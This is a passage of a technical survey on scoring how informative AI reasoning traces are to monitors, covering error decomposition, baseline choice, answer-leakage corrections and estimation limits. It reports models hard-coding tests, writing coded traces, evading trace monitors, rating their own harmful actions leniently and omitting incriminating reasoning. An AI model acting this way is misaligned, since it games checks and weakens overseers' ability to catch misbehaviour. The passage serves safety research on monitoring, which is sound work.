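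The information-theoretic paper uses the same distinction in an appendix on monitors that read the finished output. An ideal monitor that reads the output always does at least as well as an ideal monitor that reads the trace, because the attribute is a property of the output. Real monitors, however, often do better with the trace. Anwar and colleagues explain this with conditional usable information. The trace may state explicitly something that a limited monitor would struggle to find in the code.

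A milder version of the constant-answer problem appeared in *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains models to behave consistently with the rules they state. Training the model's behavior raised a predictor's accuracy without the rule from 73.0% to 78.5%. That left less for the rule to add, which reduced the measured gain from reading it. The paper notes that part of this reduction may be real, because the model may not have followed its rules on new prompts.

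### Who reads the trace

When the decoder is the model that wrote the trace, the score measures how much task-relevant information that model can get from it. Information in a private code counts in full, so the score can be high even when no monitor could read the trace. The score also applies to only one version of the model, because further training can change what the model does after a given trace. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues penalize such changes so that the model can't easily raise its score by giving old phrases new private meanings.

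A fixed prompted monitor measures what an operator would get from a particular monitoring system. Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking with high reasoning effort for most of their evaluations. If the score falls between two versions of a model while the monitor and its prompt stay the same, the cause is the new version's traces or its behavior after them. If the operator also changes the monitor, that change could be the cause instead.

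Usable information is defined by the best performance a family of decoders can achieve, and fine-tuning a decoder brings it closer to that. A fine-tuned decoder can learn a model's habits, including misleading ones, but it needs labeled examples and may do worse on traces unlike those it was trained on. It can also predict poorly despite the training. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) trained several text classifiers to predict from a trace whether the model's final response would be safe. They had F1 scores of only about 50 out of 100, where F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. A simple linear classifier trained on the model's activations scored about 70.

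That classifier used the model's activations, not the text, so its score doesn't measure what the words convey. The activations may hold information that the model never wrote down, or the same information in a form that is easier for a simple classifier to use, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. On a sample of 60 cases, the classifier also beat human annotators and prompted GPT models.

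A human decoder matters if people will read the traces. Researchers in explainable AI have long measured simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. Studies with people are hard to scale, so researchers often use language models instead. The paper warns that language models can bypass the explanation. If a language model works out the answer on its own, its correct prediction is little evidence that the explanation would help a person. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran its experiments with both human users and language models, which lets researchers check one against the other.

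### Two sources of monitor error

To predict an attribute from a trace, a monitor must, at least implicitly, predict the model's output and judge whether that output has the attribute. Anwar and colleagues write the monitor's predicted distribution over outputs as q(O|X,Z) and its judgment as v(Y|X,O). The monitor's forecast is the average of v over outputs drawn from q. The ideal monitor computes its forecast the same way, but with the model's true output probabilities, π(O|X,Z), and the true labels, g(Y|X,O).

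The monitor's total error is the KL divergence between the two forecasts, averaged over prompts and traces. To split it, Anwar and colleagues consider forecasts of the output and the attribute together. The ideal joint forecast is π × g and the monitor's is q × v. Two joint forecasts differ at least as much as the forecasts of the attribute alone, because discarding the output can only hide differences. The divergence between the joint forecasts is a sum of two parts, so:

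total error ≤ KL(π‖q) + KL(g‖v)

with both terms averaged over the cases that the model produces. The first term is the information gap, the mismatch between how the monitor expects the model to act on the trace and how the model does act on it. The second is the elicitation error, the mismatch between the monitor's judgment of an output and the true label. The monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most the square root of twice the total error, in nats.

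Suppose that after reading a trace, the monitor assigns a 60% probability to the model hard-coding the tests, when the model actually does so 90% of the time. The information gap is then 0.33 bits. If the monitor also assigns an 80% probability of being a hack to a hard-coded program and 5% to a general solution, the elicitation error is 0.30 bits. The monitor's forecast of a hack is 50%, while the ideal is 90%, so the total error is 0.53 bits, less than the 0.62-bit sum of the two terms.

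The terms give only an upper limit because the errors can cancel. If a monitor predicts a general solution whenever the model is about to cheat, and also classifies general solutions as cheating, the two errors will cancel and its verdict will be right. Fixing only one of them would make the monitor worse.

The two errors have different remedies. An operator can shrink the information gap by choosing a monitor that better predicts the model, or by training one on samples of the model's prompts, traces and outputs. This training needs no misbehavior labels. The operator can shrink the elicitation error by using a more capable monitor, writing a better prompt or letting the monitor reason for longer. Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor's results improved with more computation, and improved more steeply when it could read the trace.

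Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate in current models, which have little ability to hide reasoning in ordinary-looking text. They cite monitors that accepted misleading rationalizations or followed instructions planted in the text. If models began to encode their reasoning, the information gap could become the larger problem.

### Using the model as its own monitor

Letting the model predict its own output removes the information gap. Then q equals π, the first term is zero, and only the elicitation error remains. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain why, as Stickland and Korbak reported in 2025, a model trained to write coded traces was its own best monitor. In the numerical example, a monitor that correctly expected the model to cheat 90% of the time, but judged programs as before, would forecast 72.5%. Its total error would fall from 0.53 bits to 0.13.

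Giving the trace to a second copy of the model and asking whether the first is about to cheat does not necessarily make q equal π. The second copy is responding to a different prompt, and its verdict may not match what it would do if it continued from the trace. To make q equal π, the operator has to let the model continue from the original prompt and trace, sample its outputs, and have something judge whether they cheat.

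A model can still misjudge a finished output that is already in its context. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code patches and rate their correctness from 0 to 10. When a patch appeared in a fresh conversation as part of the user's message, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one.) When the model wrote and rated a patch in the same response, the AUROC fell to 0.89. The patch was already written when the model rated it, so the model had no output left to predict and the whole drop was elicitation error.

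The leniency was worst on bad work. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that implemented a malicious instruction hidden in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. Longer reasoning did not consistently help. Telling a model that it had written the text made little difference by itself, so the bias seems to come from the text's place in the conversation. An operator who uses a model to judge its own outputs can avoid most of the problem by moving those outputs to a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues also warn that tests on other models' outputs can overstate how well a self-monitor will work in use.

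### Attributes of the computation

The theory covers attributes of the output, but many safety questions are about properties of the model or its computation, such as whether the model knows it is being tested. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their causal graph applies when a monitor looks for such properties. A model might write the same program whether or not it suspects a test. The attribute is then not a function of the prompt and the output, so the decomposition fails. If the model always writes the same program, the trace has no information about the output, but it could still reveal that the model suspected a test.

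Questions about why a model acted raise the same difficulty. In the medical-diagnosis experiment by Bürger and colleagues, a correct diagnosis looked the same whether or not the patient's sex had influenced it. Guan and colleagues run a model with and without some change to its input, such as an added hint, and ask a monitor whether the change influenced the behavior. They determine the correct answer by comparing the runs, because no single output contains it.

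A reader can predict a model's answer from its trace and still misjudge which steps led to it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), 80 people read traces for math problems that an educated adult could easily solve, and tried to pick which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if removed. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. For one problem about a runner's weekly distance, the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Most of these readers could surely have predicted the model's final answer, which was correct on every problem. Their low scores are a reason not to trust a person's account of how a model reached its answer, but they don't show that people can't use traces to monitor outputs.

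### Matching the target and decoder to the question

| Question | Target | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reasoning help to solve the task? | The correct answer | The model or person who would use the reasoning |
| How much can the model itself get from its trace? | The model's output | The model that wrote the trace |
| Will the monitor we use catch a known kind of misbehavior? | A labeled attribute of the output | That monitor, with its actual prompt |
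| Could a monitor of this size learn to catch it? | A labeled attribute of the output | A model of that size, fine-tuned on labeled cases |
| Could another model anticipate behavior that nobody has thought to label? | The model's output | A different model, preferably trained on samples of the first model's traces and outputs |
| Does the trace help people foresee what the model will do? | The model's output, or its output on a related input | People |
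| Did a particular fact or step influence the model? | None of these | An intervention test is needed |

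## Choosing the baseline and discounting a stated answer

A usable-information score is the decoder's loss without the trace minus its loss with it, so the same trace can score high or low depending on what input the decoder gets without the trace. That input might be the prompt alone, or the prompt followed by filler, traces from the model's other attempts, or a sentence that reveals the answer.

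### What each baseline subtracts

Suppose a model answers C to a four-option question, and a decoder has to predict that answer. After reading the trace, the decoder gives C a probability of 90%. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much the score can change while the trace stays the same.

| What the decoder reads in place of the trace | Probability of C | Score of the trace (bits) |
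|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 1.85 |
| The numbers from 1 to 100 | 30% | 1.58 |
| Traces from the model's other attempts, one at a time | 73% on average | 0.30 |
| "The answer is C" | 95% | −0.08 |

Subtracting an empty-trace baseline removes only what the decoder can work out from the prompt. The score still counts everything else the trace contributes, including any stated answer and the benefit of the extra computation a language model can do when it has more tokens to read.

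A string of numbers gives the decoder those extra tokens but no information about the problem, so using it as the baseline subtracts the benefit of length. Reasoning about a different problem is a riskier baseline because it can mislead the decoder. If that reasoning lowered the probability of C to 10%, the score would rise to 3.17 bits, and the trace being scored would get credit merely for not being misleading.

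In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues compare each trace with the other traces that the model wrote for the same prompt. They sample n traces and outputs and score attempt i as

log π(o_i|x,z_i) − log[(1/n) Σ_k π(o_i|x,z_k)]

where π is the model's own probability for an output. They then divide by the number of tokens in the output. This subtracts whatever the attempts have in common, such as a standard method or a shared conclusion. In the table, four attempts in five lead to C, so most of the other traces predict C as well and the score is low.

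That makes the baseline useful for telling which of several things a model is about to do, such as whether it will hard-code the tests on this attempt or solve the task honestly. It is a poor test of whether reasoning helps, because traces that all lead to the same answer score about zero, as in the multiplication example. The score also can't exceed log n, where n is the number of attempts, because the average includes the attempt's own trace and so can't fall below 1/n of the probability that this trace gives the output. With 32 attempts, the maximum is 5 bits for the whole output.

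A restatement of the answer is the hardest baseline to beat. The trace in the table scores slightly below zero because the decoder gives C a slightly lower probability with the trace than with the restatement. Researchers who use this baseline usually give the decoder the restatement in both conditions, so that the score measures what the trace adds. If adding the trace raised the probability of C from 95% to 98%, the trace would score 0.04 bits. The score would be this small because a decoder that already has the answer can't gain much, even from excellent reasoning.

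### Getting a model to answer without reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning even when a researcher asks for the answer alone, so that request does not guarantee an empty-trace baseline. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons between models answering with and without a reasoning strategy. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning in the condition meant to have none.

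The researchers then measured how much this matters, using 36 models: 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters, six larger ones, and Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, with its reasoning mode off. Each model answered every question under three conditions. In the first, it reasoned step by step. In the "requested" baseline, the prompt asked for the final answer without any working. In the "forced" baseline, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens, which is enough for a number but too few for a calculation.

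On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the 29 smaller models wrote more than 16 tokens in 43% of their requested answers. About two thirds of those long answers contained a real reasoning step. They were right 38% of the time, against 18% for forced answers and 47% for step-by-step answers to the same questions, so the supposed baseline already included much of the benefit of reasoning. Models also wrote more on harder questions, where a trace can add the most.

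Qwen4-Max was the most accurate of the 36 models on both mathematics benchmarks. On 398 MATH-500 problems, step-by-step reasoning improved its accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points over its requested answers, but by 16.0 points over its forced answers. It had written long answers to 79% of the requests. If long requested answers are as accurate as step-by-step ones, and short ones are as accurate as forced ones, the gain over requested answers should be 21% of the gain over forced answers, or about 3.4 points. This is close to the 2.7 points that Ariel and colleagues observed.

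The choice of baseline also affects comparisons between models. In about one in five pairs of models, switching baselines reversed which model gained more. On MATH-500, each additional point of accuracy without step-by-step reasoning went with about 1.07 more points of gain under the forced baseline, but only 0.03 under the requested one. A researcher using requested answers would therefore conclude that stronger models gain hardly any more from reasoning than weaker ones.

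In terms of usable information, the two baselines describe different decoders. A forced answer comes from a decoder that must predict immediately, while a requested answer comes from one that may write its own trace first. With a requested answer as the baseline, the difference therefore measures what the supplied trace adds to any trace the decoder writes itself. Either baseline can be sensible, as long as the decoder has the same freedom with and without the supplied trace. Someone testing a monitor that reasons before giving its verdict should let it reason in both conditions, but measuring how much a model gets from its trace requires preventing it from writing another one in the baseline.

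Forcing an answer by beginning the model's reply can itself change accuracy. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote long answers to only 4% of the MATH-500 requests, so its requested and forced baselines should have matched. But it got 36% right when asked for the answer and 51% when the researchers began its reply, a difference that hidden reasoning doesn't explain. Requested answers, however, are very sensitive to the prompt's wording. On GSM8K, the models' answers were all long when the prompt didn't mention working, and a third were still long when it forbade working "under any circumstances". Forced accuracy stayed between 23% and 25% across these prompts.

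Ariel and colleagues recommend that researchers report how they obtained the direct answer and what share of answers were long. Computing the share only requires counting tokens, but it is a rough guide. On HotpotQA, many answers are long names, so length didn't indicate reasoning and the correction for long answers didn't help.

### Models that do more without a trace

The problem is becoming harder to avoid, because users can no longer switch off reasoning in the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An outside researcher who can't write the start of the model's reply has to ask for an immediate answer and check that the model complied.

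*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes such a test from September 2026. The prompt told Astra that it was in "immediate-recall mode" and that the first token of its reply had to be the answer. With reasoning effort set to low, Astra used essentially no reasoning tokens. It scored 89% on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, compared with 64% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 without a trace. On competition mathematics, Astra scored 77% and GPT-5.5 scored 39%. The two models had different prompts and settings, so the comparison isn't exact, but prompt wording is unlikely to explain gaps this wide on so many tests.

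Given these results, a trace could raise GPT-5.5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond by at most 36 points, and Astra's by at most 11. A lower score for Astra's traces would therefore not show that they are harder to read, so a developer tracking the score across models should report both losses and the difference. The baseline is likely to keep improving, since Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task models can complete without a trace has doubled roughly every year.

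The Astra test also shows why filler is sometimes worth including. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 points, although the numbers contain nothing about the problems. A comparison with an empty trace would credit some of that improvement to the words of the reasoning trace. The effect on GPQA Diamond was under 4 points. On a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, counting to 10 lowered accuracy by 14 points. Researchers therefore can't assume that filler is harmless, and should report the empty baseline next to it.

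The baseline score also indicates to a monitor's operator which tasks a model could do without leaving a record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade its trace monitors when instructed to, but suggests that the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra solved 40-minute mathematics problems without written working, so many tasks may fall into that category.

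### Early attempts to discount a stated answer

Researchers who study explanations encountered answer leakage before reasoning models existed. They worked with rationales, which are short explanations that a person or model writes to justify an answer. A rationale can make an answer easy to predict simply by stating it, and the usual measures gave full credit for this.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) classifies a rationale as leaking if a decoder can predict the model's answer from it without seeing the question. It measures how much the rationales improve the decoder's accuracy in the leaking and non-leaking groups, then averages the two gains with equal weight. Suppose that 90 of 100 rationales leak and raise accuracy by 60 points, while the other 10 raise it by 10 points. The ordinary average gain is 55 points, and the adjusted gain is 35.

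This stops a large number of leaking rationales from dominating the score, but it doesn't separate a stated answer from a well-argued one. A complete argument also lets a decoder work out the answer without seeing the question, so it is put in the leaking group too. If every rationale leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, changed the baseline instead. They combined each question and answer into a sentence that explains nothing, which they call a vacuous rationale. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They fine-tuned one decoder to predict the answer from that sentence, b, and another to predict it from the sentence together with the real rationale, r. The score is

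REV = log p(y|r,b) − log p(y|b)

A positive score means that the rationale adds new information that supports the answer. A score of zero means that it adds nothing to the vacuous sentence, and a negative score means that it counts against the answer. Human-written rationales averaged 0.79 on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. They averaged only 0.08 on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, because many just filled in a template such as "A implies B".

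REV scores how well a rationale supports an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Chen and colleagues used it to score the traces of two early language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, on commonsense questions, with each model's own answers as the target. LaMDA's traces averaged 0.99 and GPT-3's averaged 0.92, even though LaMDA answered 59% of the questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 77%.

REV's baseline contains the answer. If the decoder can read the answer off the vacuous sentence, its loss is already near zero and the rationale has nothing to add. REV works on the mushroom question partly because the decoder sees neither the question nor the options, so it still has to work out whether the answer was "refrigerator" or "mushrooms". REV fails on yes-or-no questions. When the question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the vacuous sentence is affirmative, which reveals that the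 answer is yes. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested REV on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer. Human-written lists of relevant facts scored −0.04, while a bare statement such as "The answer is True" scored 0.15.

### How RORA removes the leaking words

RORA goes back to using the question alone as its baseline and tries to make the decoder ignore the parts of the rationale that leak the answer. In the notation of usable information, Jiang and colleagues want to measure I_V(R∖R_L → Y|X), where X is the question, R is the rationale and R_L is its leaking part. They approximate this in three steps.

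The method first identifies words that leak the answer. It trains a very simple text classifier to predict the answer from the rationale alone, then calculates how much each word contributes to the predictions, averaged over the dataset. The classifier is deliberately too weak to follow an argument, so the words it relies on are likely to be shortcuts, such as "True" in "The answer is True".

A small language model then rewrites the marked words once for each possible answer, so that "The answer is True" appears in one version of the data and "The answer is False" in another. The rest of the rationale mostly stays the same, and the correct answer doesn't change, so the leaking words no longer reliably predict it. Blanking them out would be less effective, because the gap can itself be a clue. In "Norris [blank] ride the horse", the form of the verb suggests that the missing words were "did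 not".

Finally, they train a decoder on all the versions together, with a penalty for relying on anything that predicts the answer in one version and not in another. The training loss is

Σ_e [L_e + λ·(gradient of L_e with respect to a scaling factor)²]

where L_e is the decoder's loss on version e. The gradient shows how much the decoder could improve on that version by making all its predictions more or less confident. A decoder that trusts the word "True" would benefit from more confidence in the version where the word is right and from less where it is wrong, so it pays the penalty. A decoder that relies on the facts about horses and people would not. RORA's score is this decoder's average log probability for the correct answer on the original, unedited rationales, minus that of a decoder trained on the questions alone.

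The StrategyQA results show how much the correction matters:

| Rationale | Score without RORA's corrections | RORA score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| The same facts with the answer appended | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.038 |

Without the corrections, appending the answer raised the score more than fivefold, to 0.673 nats, which is nearly all of the 0.693 nats in an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The answer scored the same without the facts, so the facts added nothing to the score once the answer was present. Under RORA, the facts scored almost the same with or without the answer appended, and the answer alone scored very low.

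RORA's scores for individual rationales correlated better than REV's with people's judgments of how much new information the rationales gave, but still only loosely (0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV). The scores also depend on the decoder, as usable information always does. Using DeBERTaV3-large instead of T5-base as the final decoder raised the score of the human-written facts from 0.115 to 0.381. The researcher also has to choose λ. When λ was too low, stated answers still inflated the score. When it was above about 100, the decoder began to ignore useful content too, and all the scores fell toward zero.

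REV and RORA are now mainly of historical interest. Both used small decoders that researchers had to fine-tune for each dataset, and rationales that were often only a few sentences long. A current reasoning trace may run to thousands of words, consider several wrong answers and reach the right one gradually, so it is less clear where reasoning ends and leakage begins. RORA also detects leaks best when the same words give the answer away in every case. In a set of mathematics problems, each answer is a different number, so averaging over the dataset would not detect the leak. The distinction between new information and a restated answer still matters, and researchers now test for it more directly by adding answers to traces and removing them.

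### Copied answers in reasoning traces

Anwar and colleagues ran such tests because they were training models to write traces that carry more information about the output, and a model might do that by copying its final answer into the trace. They took 50 GPQA prompts with 32 attempts each, altered the traces, and measured how well the trained model could predict its original outputs from the altered traces, using the other attempts as the baseline.

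| Trace | Score (thousandths of a nat per output token) |
|---|---|
| Original reasoning | 100.1 |
| Answer only | 102.7 |
| Original reasoning with the answer appended | 105.1 |
| Reasoning about another question, then the answer | −105.9 |

Replacing the reasoning with the answer hardly changed the score, so a model has little to gain from doing so. Repeating the answer five times also made almost no difference. The differences among the top three rows are small compared with the standard errors of about 9, but all the rows use the same prompts, so the comparison is somewhat more reliable than those errors suggest.

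The answer-only traces reached 56% of the nominal ceiling of 184.1. Anwar and colleagues take this as a sign that a real language model doesn't use a stated answer as well as an ideal decoder would. The baseline may explain part of the shortfall, because an attempt can reach the ceiling only if its output has almost no chance of following any of the other 31 traces. GPQA questions have four options, so several attempts will usually agree, and even an ideal decoder would then fall short of the ceiling.

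The most surprising result is the negative score for unrelated reasoning followed by the answer. The score is imprecise, with a standard error of 55, but it is far below the others. Even with the answer in its context, the model gave its output a lower probability than it did on average with the comparison traces. On StrategyQA, however, a stated answer outweighed everything else. This is probably because Jiang and colleagues trained their uncorrected decoder on rationales that ended with the answer, so it learned to rely on that answer, while Anwar and colleagues' model had no such training. How much a stated answer inflates a score therefore depends on the decoder, and a fine-tuned decoder is especially likely to rely on it.

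Anwar and colleagues also checked whether the monitor relied on answers copied into the reasoning traces. After training on coding tasks, 34.7% of the model's traces contained a detected copy of the answer. The monitor caught 37.4% of the programs that cheated their tests, up from 1.4% before training. When the researchers deleted the copies and ran the monitor again on the same cases, it caught 35.6%, so copying explains very little of the improvement.

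They then looked only at traces that had never contained a copy, and the monitor caught 27.3% of the cheating programs. This comparison is harder to interpret because it uses a different set of cases. Traces with copies may also have been more explicit in other ways, which would have made them easier to judge even after the copied text was deleted. On several of the other benchmarks, the detector looked for the complete final response, so it would have missed a paraphrase or a partial copy.

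### When a stated answer should count

A measure of reasoning quality should discount any answer stated in the trace. Otherwise, the trace "The answer is True" scores at least as well as one that contains the facts.

A monitor's operator usually wants a stated answer to count. If the target is whether a program hard-codes its tests, the sentence "I'll just return the expected values" nearly states it. If many cheating traces contained a similar sentence, RORA would mark its words as leaking and train the decoder to ignore them. The traces that are easiest to monitor could then score close to zero. Hase and colleagues had already cautioned that leakage doesn't make an explanation bad.

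Stating the output is different from stating the attribute that the monitor is looking for. If a trace contains a draft of the whole program, it states the output, but the monitor still has to notice that the program hard-codes its tests. The monitor doesn't have to infer this from the code if the trace states the plan to hard-code them.

The right baseline for a monitor is whatever it would have without the trace. If the monitor reads the finished program anyway, the program belongs in the baseline, and a copy of it in the trace scores zero. A statement in the trace that the program is hard-coded can still score well if the monitor is too weak to spot the hard-coding in the program itself. If the monitor has to act before the output takes effect, the program isn't available yet, and even a plain copy has value. For example, an agent that writes down a command before running it gives the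 monitor a chance to block it.

Even when a stated intention deserves full credit, an operator should know how much of the score depends on it, because a model can easily leave it out. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its trace. Suppose two monitors each catch 60% of cheating programs, but after the operator removes every admission from the traces, one still catches 50% and the other catches 5%. The second monitor would miss almost all cheating if the next model stopped writing admissions. The operator can measure this dependence by scoring the traces twice, once as the model wrote them and once with the admissions rewritten so that nothing shows they were removed.

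## Estimating the score from samples

In the worked examples, we assumed that the decoder's best losses were known. In practice, a researcher has a finite set of traces and must both find a good decoder and measure its loss. Errors in either step can be larger than the score itself.

### From traces to an interval

The researcher runs the model on a set of questions, often several times each, and saves every prompt, trace and output along with the target. The researcher then splits the questions into three groups: one for fitting the decoders, one for choosing settings such as when to stop training, and one for the final score. All attempts at a question must stay in the same group. Otherwise, a decoder fitted without traces could memorize a question's usual answer and repeat it on the held-out attempts, which would lower the baseline loss and make the trace seem less informative. Near-copies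 of a question, such as the same word problem with different numbers, should also stay in the same group.

The researcher next fits two decoders from the same starting model. One reads only the baseline input, such as the prompt, and the other also reads the trace. If the decoder is a fixed monitor, the researcher instead writes two prompts for it, one with the trace and one without. Both versions predict the target for every held-out case. Each case's score is the log loss without the trace minus the log loss with it, and the estimate is the average of these scores.

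Subtracting the losses case by case makes the estimate more precise, because a hard question tends to raise both. Suppose each loss has a standard deviation of 2 bits and the correlation between them is 0.72. Their difference then has a standard deviation of 1.5 bits, compared with 2.8 bits if the two losses came from unrelated cases.

The interval also has to allow for repeated attempts at the same question. With 200 held-out questions and five traces each, treating the 1,000 scores as independent gives a 95% interval of ±0.09 bits. If scores for the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the correct interval is about ±0.16 bits, so an average of 0.12 bits is not clearly above zero. To get the wider interval, the researcher can average the scores within each question and use the spread of the 200 averages, or resample whole questions. The 1,000 traces in this example give about the same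 precision as 333 traces from different questions, so for the same budget, adding new questions usually improves the estimate more than adding attempts at old ones.

This interval reflects the choice of test questions but not random variation in fitting the decoders. Refitting them with different random seeds and training questions shows how much that variation changes the score.

### When a decoder is undertrained

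Training may not find the best decoder in the family. Suppose the best possible loss is 1.5 bits without the trace and 0.9 bits with it, for a score of 0.6. If the baseline decoder is undertrained and reaches only 1.7 bits, the measured score rises to 0.8. If the baseline decoder reaches 1.5 bits but the one that reads traces reaches only 1.1, the measured score falls to 0.4.

A fitted decoder's expected loss on new cases can't be lower than the best in its family, but the difference between two such losses can be too high or too low. McAllester and Stratos (2018) make the same point in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* about estimating mutual information by subtracting one fitted loss from another, which gives neither an upper nor a lower bound.

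The decoder that reads traces has to learn from far longer texts, so it can be undertrained even when both decoders get the same training budget. It is safer to fit each decoder on a quarter, a half and all of the training data and compare the held-out losses. If only the trace decoder's loss is still falling when it is fit on all the data, the score is probably too low. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) build a similar check into their method, repeating each estimate on smaller subsets to see whether it drifts with sample size.

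### How much the sampling guarantee promises

Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the sampling error. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate differs from the true V-information by at most

4R + 2B·√(2·ln(1/δ)/N)

N is the number of independent cases, and B is the largest absolute value a log probability can have. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the decoders in the family can fit random noise in a sample of N cases. The theorem applies when the researcher fits and scores the decoders on the same cases, so R accounts for overfitting.

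Suppose log loss can't exceed 10 nats, so no decoder gives the true outcome a probability below about 0.005%. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, which gives 90% confidence rather than 95%, the second term is 2 × 10 × √(2 × 3.0/1,000), or about 1.5 nats, before adding anything for complexity. A yes-or-no attribute has at most 0.69 nats of entropy, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any possible score. Reducing the term to 0.1 nats would take about 240,000 cases.

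The limit is this loose because it has to hold for every distribution and every decoder in the family at once. If a researcher fits the decoders first and then scores them on held-out cases, the complexity term disappears. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, then gives ±0.77 nats for the same 1,000 cases. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 nat, the usual interval based on their spread is only about ±0.05 nats. However, both intervals describe the two decoders the researcher fitted, which may not be the best in the family.

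The guarantee is more useful for showing how the error changes. Its second term halves when the number of cases quadruples, and a more flexible family of decoders needs more data.

### Why mutual information is harder to estimate

Mutual information allows for every possible decoder, so its estimation error isn't kept down by a limited family of decoders. Counting fails even for a yes-or-no attribute. Long traces almost never match word for word, so a table of how often each trace precedes a cheating program would have one case per row, and every trace would appear to predict its label perfectly even if the labels were random.

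Neural estimators use a trained network instead of a table. A contrastive estimator such as InfoNCE takes a batch of pairs, for example traces and outputs, and trains the network to pick each item's true partner from the batch. With a batch of 128 pairs, picking the right partner provides at most log₂ 128 = 7 bits of information, so the estimate can't go higher. In tests with batches of that size, Abdelaleem and colleagues found that InfoNCE leveled off near 7 bits while the true value kept rising.

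Other estimators have no such ceiling but are less stable. Xu and colleagues note that the variance of NWJ grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information. SMILE limits extreme values to reduce the variance, but in tests by Abdelaleem and colleagues it overestimated mutual information when the true value was high. Every estimator in those tests underestimated mutual information when the two variables had a strongly nonlinear relationship.

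A better network can't fully solve this. McAllester and Stratos consider any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that, with at least 50 samples, the bound will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is about 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million. The proof relies on the fact that you can't tell from a modest sample whether the number of rare outcomes is enormous or merely large, because hardly any of them appear twice in either case. A method that avoids overestimating when the number is merely large therefore can't report a high value when it is enormous.

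This limit matters for long outputs, which can share hundreds of bits with a trace, but not for a yes-or-no attribute, which can share at most 1 bit. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating large values by subtracting two fitted losses, though this comes without a guarantee. The calculation is the same as for usable information, but here the decoders' limits cause errors in the estimate instead of being part of the definition.

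*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared estimators based on nearest neighbors, trained classifiers and generative models, and found that each kind beat the others in some settings. The basic obstacles it lists include sensitivity to small amounts of added noise and a data requirement that grows exponentially with the true mutual information.

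Abdelaleem and colleagues are more optimistic about data with a simple underlying structure. They got reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples of 500-dimensional variables that depended on each other through only a few hidden factors. Their method reports confidence intervals and flags unreliable estimates. They tested it on synthetic data and images, so it may not work as well on reasoning traces.

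### The K-trace estimator

A researcher with access to a model's probabilities can use the model as the decoder without further training. The score that uses the model's other attempts as its baseline does this, comparing an output's likelihood after its own trace with its average likelihood after all K traces for the same prompt.

Suppose an output has a likelihood of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three others. The average of the four is 0.3, so the score is log₂(0.8/0.3) = 1.42 bits. With four traces, the score can be at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In their information-theoretic paper, Anwar and colleagues use 16 traces, which raises the maximum to 4 bits.

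If the same output had followed one of the traces that gave it a likelihood of 0.1, the score would have been −1.58 bits. But the first trace produces this output eight times as often as such a trace, so high scores outweigh low ones. Weighting each trace's score by how often the trace produces the output gives an average of 0.58 bits. The same reasoning applies to any output, so the expected score can't be negative.

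Anwar and colleagues nevertheless report averages of −0.116 and −0.160 nats per token for two of their training setups on math problems. A mismatch between sampling and scoring may be the cause. They sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common. If they computed the likelihoods from the model's unadjusted probabilities, outputs that were unlikely after their own traces would have appeared too often and lowered the average. A clearly negative average is therefore a reason to check the setup.

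Using few traces also makes the score too low. Suppose half of a model's traces always lead to one program and half to another, so that a trace carries 1 bit about the program. The expected score is 0.78 bits with four traces and 0.95 with 16. The researcher can remove the ceiling by leaving the output's own trace out of the average. In the first example, the other three likelihoods average 0.133, which gives a score of 2.58 bits instead of 1.42. This second score is too high on average, so the true value lies between the two, apart from sampling error.

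### Long outputs
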